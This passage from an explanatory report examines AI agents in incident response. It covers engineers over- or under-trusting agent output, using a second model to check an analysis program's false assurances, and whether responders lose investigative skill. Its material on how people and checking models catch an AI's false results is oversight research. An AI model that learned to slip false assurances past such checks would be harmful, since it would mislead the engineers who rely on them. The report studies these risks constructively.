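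A second agent takes less staff time but may miss the same things as the first, especially if both read the same telemetry. It is more useful for checking specific claims. Liu and Gao had a model check each of the analysis program's claims in a separate step, then gave the results to the model looking for flaws. When the program gave false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on new cases from 54% to 66%. Another model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Telling models to treat the program's claims as unverified worked well at first, but most of the improvement disappeared on new cases. Instructions to verify worked better for Yang and colleagues, reducing reliance on false results from all three tools.

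**Planted errors** are deliberate mistakes in practice diagnoses. None of these studies tested whether they keep engineers alert, but several used misleading advice to measure how people or models respond to it. A company could do the same with old incidents, mixing right and wrong diagnoses so that engineers can't simply reject everything. Planting errors during a real outage would be reckless. The company would need many exercises to learn much, because an engineer who catches six of ten planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

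*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This is another reason to prefer reports with queries an engineer can rerun.

### When engineers ignore good advice

Engineers can also trust a machine too little. In the 1,000-incident example, they fail to use ten of the machine's correct answers. False alarms can make this much more common.

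In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff named over-reliance on language models as a central concern, although the time they already spend on false alarms also increases the risk of missing real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that security analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible share are confirmed break-ins. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the data breach at the American retailer Target, where security software raised alerts that got lost among the many others.

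Ignoring a noisy agent can seem sensible for a long time. Suppose an agent flags 50 possible incidents a month, two of them real, and each takes five minutes to check. There is about a 66% chance that the first ten are all false. An engineer who then stops reading saves about three hours a month and misses both real incidents. Reducing the false alarms, or making each one quicker to dismiss, would help more than asking engineers to pay more attention, which won't change those odds.

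A good agent can also direct attention to the right cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money). Analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails and didn't simply approve the agent's verdict when it judged an email malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most vendors offer.

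That finding about approval covers emails that the agent called malicious. When the agent wrongly calls an email safe, it gives a false assurance, which Liu and Gao's models tended to accept. Analysts who spend more time on malicious emails may also have less time to catch these errors. A team could look for them by reviewing a random sample of the emails that the agent cleared. If one in 200 cleared emails were malicious, analysts would need to review about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

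## Do engineers lose the skill to investigate without the machine?

An engineer who relies too much on an agent may prolong an outage, and after several years may no longer be able to investigate alone. No published study has measured whether incident responders lose this skill. In the Amazon runbook study, D'Antonio and Xie kept their agent active on every incident and never tested the engineers without it. The concern therefore rests on an argument about industrial plants and on measurements from other kinds of work, mainly programming and medicine.

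### Bainbridge's argument

The argument comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. It has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to the operator.
2. Operators build and keep their skill by doing the work. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall that knowledge less easily if they seldom use it.
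3. An operator who mostly watches a computer therefore loses skill.
4. The operator has to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.
5. People therefore meet the hardest cases less prepared than they were before the automation.

In one of her examples, an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. The beginner then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. An operator who has only monitored the process for years may be a beginner again. An engineer who rarely writes queries has a similar problem with an empty graph, which could mean an outage or a mistake in the query.

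Bainbridge separated this long-term knowledge from knowledge of what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An engineer who joins an incident late also lacks knowledge of the current state. A good handover from the agent can supply that within minutes, but long-term knowledge takes much longer to rebuild. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would never acquire.

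### Does the argument hold for cloud services?

Automation is taking over routine incidents at some companies. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a very large network operation that moved more incidents to fully automatic repair as the procedures proved reliable, which left engineers more time for unfamiliar failures. The paper presents this as a benefit. Engineers can also lose practice to an agent that has no permission to change anything. When the Kiro team's agent finishes an investigation before anyone reads the ticket, the engineer still makes the decision but doesn't do the searching.

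It is less clear whether routine incidents prepare engineers for rare ones. According to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), an engineer who has seen a type of fault before recognizes its symptoms and goes straight to the likely cause, while a newcomer has to reason from first principles. If engineers learned only recognition from routine incidents, losing that practice would matter little for new faults, which they could not recognize anyway. Bainbridge herself considered recognition training insufficient for unknown faults.

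Engineers' knowledge of the system should carry over, such as which services depend on which and what "healthy" looks like. Great Circle (2026), an incident management consultancy, gives the example of an autoscaler, software that adds servers when traffic grows. It starts so many frontends at once that their connection requests overwhelm the database. The new frontends time out before they are ready, and the autoscaler tries again. The engineers who respond need to understand scaling, which perhaps none of them has thought about since the autoscaler took over. Great Circle considers this loss of knowledge worthwhile, like most others of its kind, but expects AI to cause deeper losses because it automates more kinds of work and does so faster.

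Engineers are left with some easy cases as well as the hardest ones. Agents do worse on unfamiliar faults, as the SREGym tests showed, but they also fail on easy ones when they lack access. ARGUS couldn't trace the deleted image, but another engineer did so with one look at Amazon's console. Engineers will keep getting some simple practice like this until companies give agents the access they need.

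The argument is plausible for cloud services, then, but it gives no indication of how large the loss is or how quickly it happens.

### A prediction from Rootly

In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026), a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, argues that responders safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. He still likes agents that fix a capacity problem at night without waking anyone. He predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall while the time for complex incidents rises sharply.

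Kalache offers no data for this argument. He recommends incident simulations, and his employer, Rootly, has partnered with Uptime Labs on them. His prediction is testable if companies look at more than the average time per incident. In the earlier example, a team handles 90 routine incidents a month at 20 minutes each and ten hard ones at three hours each. If an agent cuts the routine ones to five minutes while the hard ones grow to four hours, the average still falls from 36 minutes to 28.5.

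Kalache compares engineers with airline pilots, who rehearse engine shutdowns in simulators even though they may never have one in flight. US rules require captains to have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months. He also cites TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew misidentified an engine problem just after takeoff and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The accident shows how little time a crew can have, but it is weak evidence for simulator training because airline pilots already train in simulators.

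In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, Elizabeth (2026) adds that people may not notice their loss of skill because AI makes their work feel easier. She says she can feel the "rust" in her own thinking, but one person's impression is weak evidence, especially of a loss that people may not notice.

### Programmers who learned with AI help

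The best experiment on a related skill is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research. The difference is fairly large, about 0.74 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one this big about 1% of the time. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which are the closest to incident investigation. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

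They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
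| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked one or two questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. The main comparison is sounder because Shen and Tamkin chose at random who got the assistant. But it covered only one session of about an hour and measured how well people learned something new. An engineer with ten years of experience might keep old skills even if AI slows the learning of new ones.

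Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because people don't have to think about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by having 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot that gave only generic code. The agent helped students finish the first task, but they understood their code less well and were not prepared to extend it without the agent. They knew they understood less but still preferred the agent.

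Losing access can also affect how long people keep trying. In a reading test from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered questions with or without AI, then all worked alone. The group that had used AI solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for the group that hadn't, and skipped more. The drop appeared within a single experiment, so it may reflect a change in effort more than a loss of ability. An on-call engineer whose agent goes down mid-incident could have the same trouble.

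The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style associated with AI was correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams. Strong programmers may use AI to add to their practice while others use it to replace practice, or the elite teams may select people who would improve anyway.

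### Two studies of endoscopists, with different results

Doctors who look for growths in the colon provide a rare chance to measure experienced professionals before and after they work with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years of experience, at four Polish centers. The centers introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

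Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The table compares only the examinations done without AI. The odds ratio is the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI divided by the odds before, so a value below 1 suggests a loss of skill.

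| Doctors | Found a growth, before | Found a growth, after | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

(The last odds ratio is close to 1 despite the higher percentage because the doctors who found the most growths performed most of the later examinations.)

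A loss of skill isn't the only possible explanation for the Polish result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The average number of advanced growths found per examination didn't fall.

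The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A modest loss of skill, with an odds ratio of 0.8, would fit both results for experienced doctors. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. People who switch back and forth may get used to waiting for the software to mark something. If so, teams whose agent is usually available but sometimes fails are more like the Polish doctors. Neither study covered a long enough period of AI use to show the effect of ten years.

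In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes a study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, and the system didn't use AI, but the result suggests that professionals can lose skills they no longer use.

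### Could agents make up for the loss?

Agents can also teach. A newcomer who reads a well-supported ARGUS report learns something about an unfamiliar system at night, when no colleague is awake to explain it. How the agent teaches seems to matter a great deal. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than classmates in an active classroom. The researchers tested them right after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much they could do later without the tutor. The tutor was designed to make students complete the reasoning steps themselves, whereas an investigation agent normally delivers the finished answer, which is what an engineer wants during an outage.

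Fewer night pages should leave engineers more rested for the incidents that do need them. None of these studies measured that benefit, but it is hard to doubt. Waking engineers for practice would make no sense when they can get the same practice in the afternoon.

Some old skills are also no longer needed. Reed observes that hardly anyone writes assembly, the low-level code that compilers now produce. Programmers could stop writing it because compilers seldom fail in ways that require a person to take over. Remembering the syntax of a query language may soon be just as unnecessary. Engineers still need to know how to choose a query that distinguishes between two hypotheses, because they use the same skill to judge an agent's diagnosis.

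The hardest question for Bainbridge's argument is whether it still holds if agents come to solve the rare cases too, which is plausible because their scores are rising quickly. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of the problem, distinguishes an AI system's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions as intended). Even an agent that could solve every incident would be no help if an outage cut it off. Palcuie uses Claude to investigate Claude's failures, which may not be possible if a failure is bad enough.

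Whether engineers should keep practicing investigation without the agent then depends on costs. Suppose eight engineers each practice for two hours a month at $100 an hour, or $19,200 a year in total, and this would shorten an outage in which the agent is unavailable by one hour. If downtime costs $5,000 a minute, that hour saves $300,000, so the practice pays for itself if such an outage happens more than once in about 15 years. If downtime costs $50 a minute, the company would need more than six such outages a year to justify the practice, and a second agent from another provider would probably be a better investment.

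If agents do become that capable and reliable, a company could reasonably let its engineers lose the skill, but it should then stop asking them to approve repairs they can't judge.

### Where junior engineers would learn

Experienced engineers may lose skills, and juniors may never acquire them. Some researchers call the second problem "never-skilling". Even if a company decides it needs only a few expert investigators, those experts have to start as beginners. In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, a talk at QCon London, Allan (2026) describes part of this as the "supervision paradox", in which relying on AI tools disrupts the training of the people who are supposed to oversee those tools later.

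Companies also have a weak incentive to fix this loss of skill. In the model in *Managing the Human Fallback*, involving a worker who is less capable than the AI lowers output today and builds skill for later, but the worker may have left by then. Workers in the model also value jobs that build their skills, so a company that trains people may find it easier to hire them.

A junior engineer could lead the investigation while the agent checks the work. The junior may learn little by relying on those checks, since the people in Shen and Tamkin's study who kept asking the AI to check or debug their code scored lowest. The agent should probably stay silent until the junior has written down a hypothesis and the evidence for it. It could then point to an observation that contradicts the hypothesis, without naming the cause. If customers are losing money, a senior engineer should stop the exercise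 and read the agent's answer.

### Practicing without the agent

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Engineers could similarly investigate some minor daytime incidents alone. The agent can still run in the background, with its report hidden for 20 minutes, so that a failed attempt does little harm.

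The AI's report has to be inaccessible to the engineers, because telling them not to read it may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after clearer warnings. Engineers with an outage to fix would have a stronger reason to look.

Simulated incidents let people practice on faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. In a simulation by Rootly and Uptime Labs, an engineer uses monitoring tools to investigate an outage at an online shop while language models play impatient colleagues in the chat. At a software school he cofounded, Kalache gave students broken systems to repair after Dropbox told him that graduates it had hired lacked troubleshooting experience. Great Circle recommends an exercise in which the AI tools are down and the team investigates by hand. A company could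 also use the faults that researchers built to test agents, since benchmarks such as SREGym come with known answers.

No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. She also warned that a picture of a steady state is not enough when the diagnosis depends on how readings change over time. By that standard, a tabletop exercise, in which people only talk through an outage, is poor practice for reading telemetry, though it is good practice for coordination.

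Reviews after an incident take less effort. They usually explain what happened, but understanding an explanation is easier than finding it, and Kalache compares learning from explanations to learning tennis by watching Serena Williams. A review could instead show the group only what was visible at 14:10, ask everyone which query they would run next, and then reveal the result. This gives people some of the practice and feedback that Bainbridge thought essential. The agent's query record makes such a review easy to prepare.

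None of these remedies has good evidence behind it yet. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both endoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Unaided practice seems the safest choice because it exercises the exact skill a company wants to keep.

### What a team could measure

Ordinary incident statistics won't show whether engineers are losing skill while the agent is working. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about AI use in general, that usage data are much better evidence of people applying skills they already have than of people forming new ones. A team would need to collect other figures, preferably starting before it adopts an agent.

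| Measure | Where it comes from | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct hypothesis when the agent is unavailable | Drills with a known cause | Engineers may learn the scenarios |
| Share of queries that could separate rival hypotheses | Query records from the same drills | Scoring requires judgment |
| Time to restore service when the agent didn't find the cause | Incident records, separate from the overall average | These incidents may be getting harder |
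| Investigations each engineer has led without seeing the agent's answer | Incident records | This counts practice, not skill |

The first measure is the most direct, but it is noisy. Suppose drill times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. If eight engineers each do one drill a quarter, the team has 32 results a year. By comparing two years of results, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of about 11 minutes, but it would probably miss a slowdown of five minutes. Several teams would have to pool their results to detect one that small.

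A large company could also use the Polish centers' method and switch the agent's reports on or off by date for minor incidents. It could then compare how well on-call engineers investigate on "off" days over a year or two, and with how well they did before the agent arrived. This would produce the first direct data on whether they are losing the skill.
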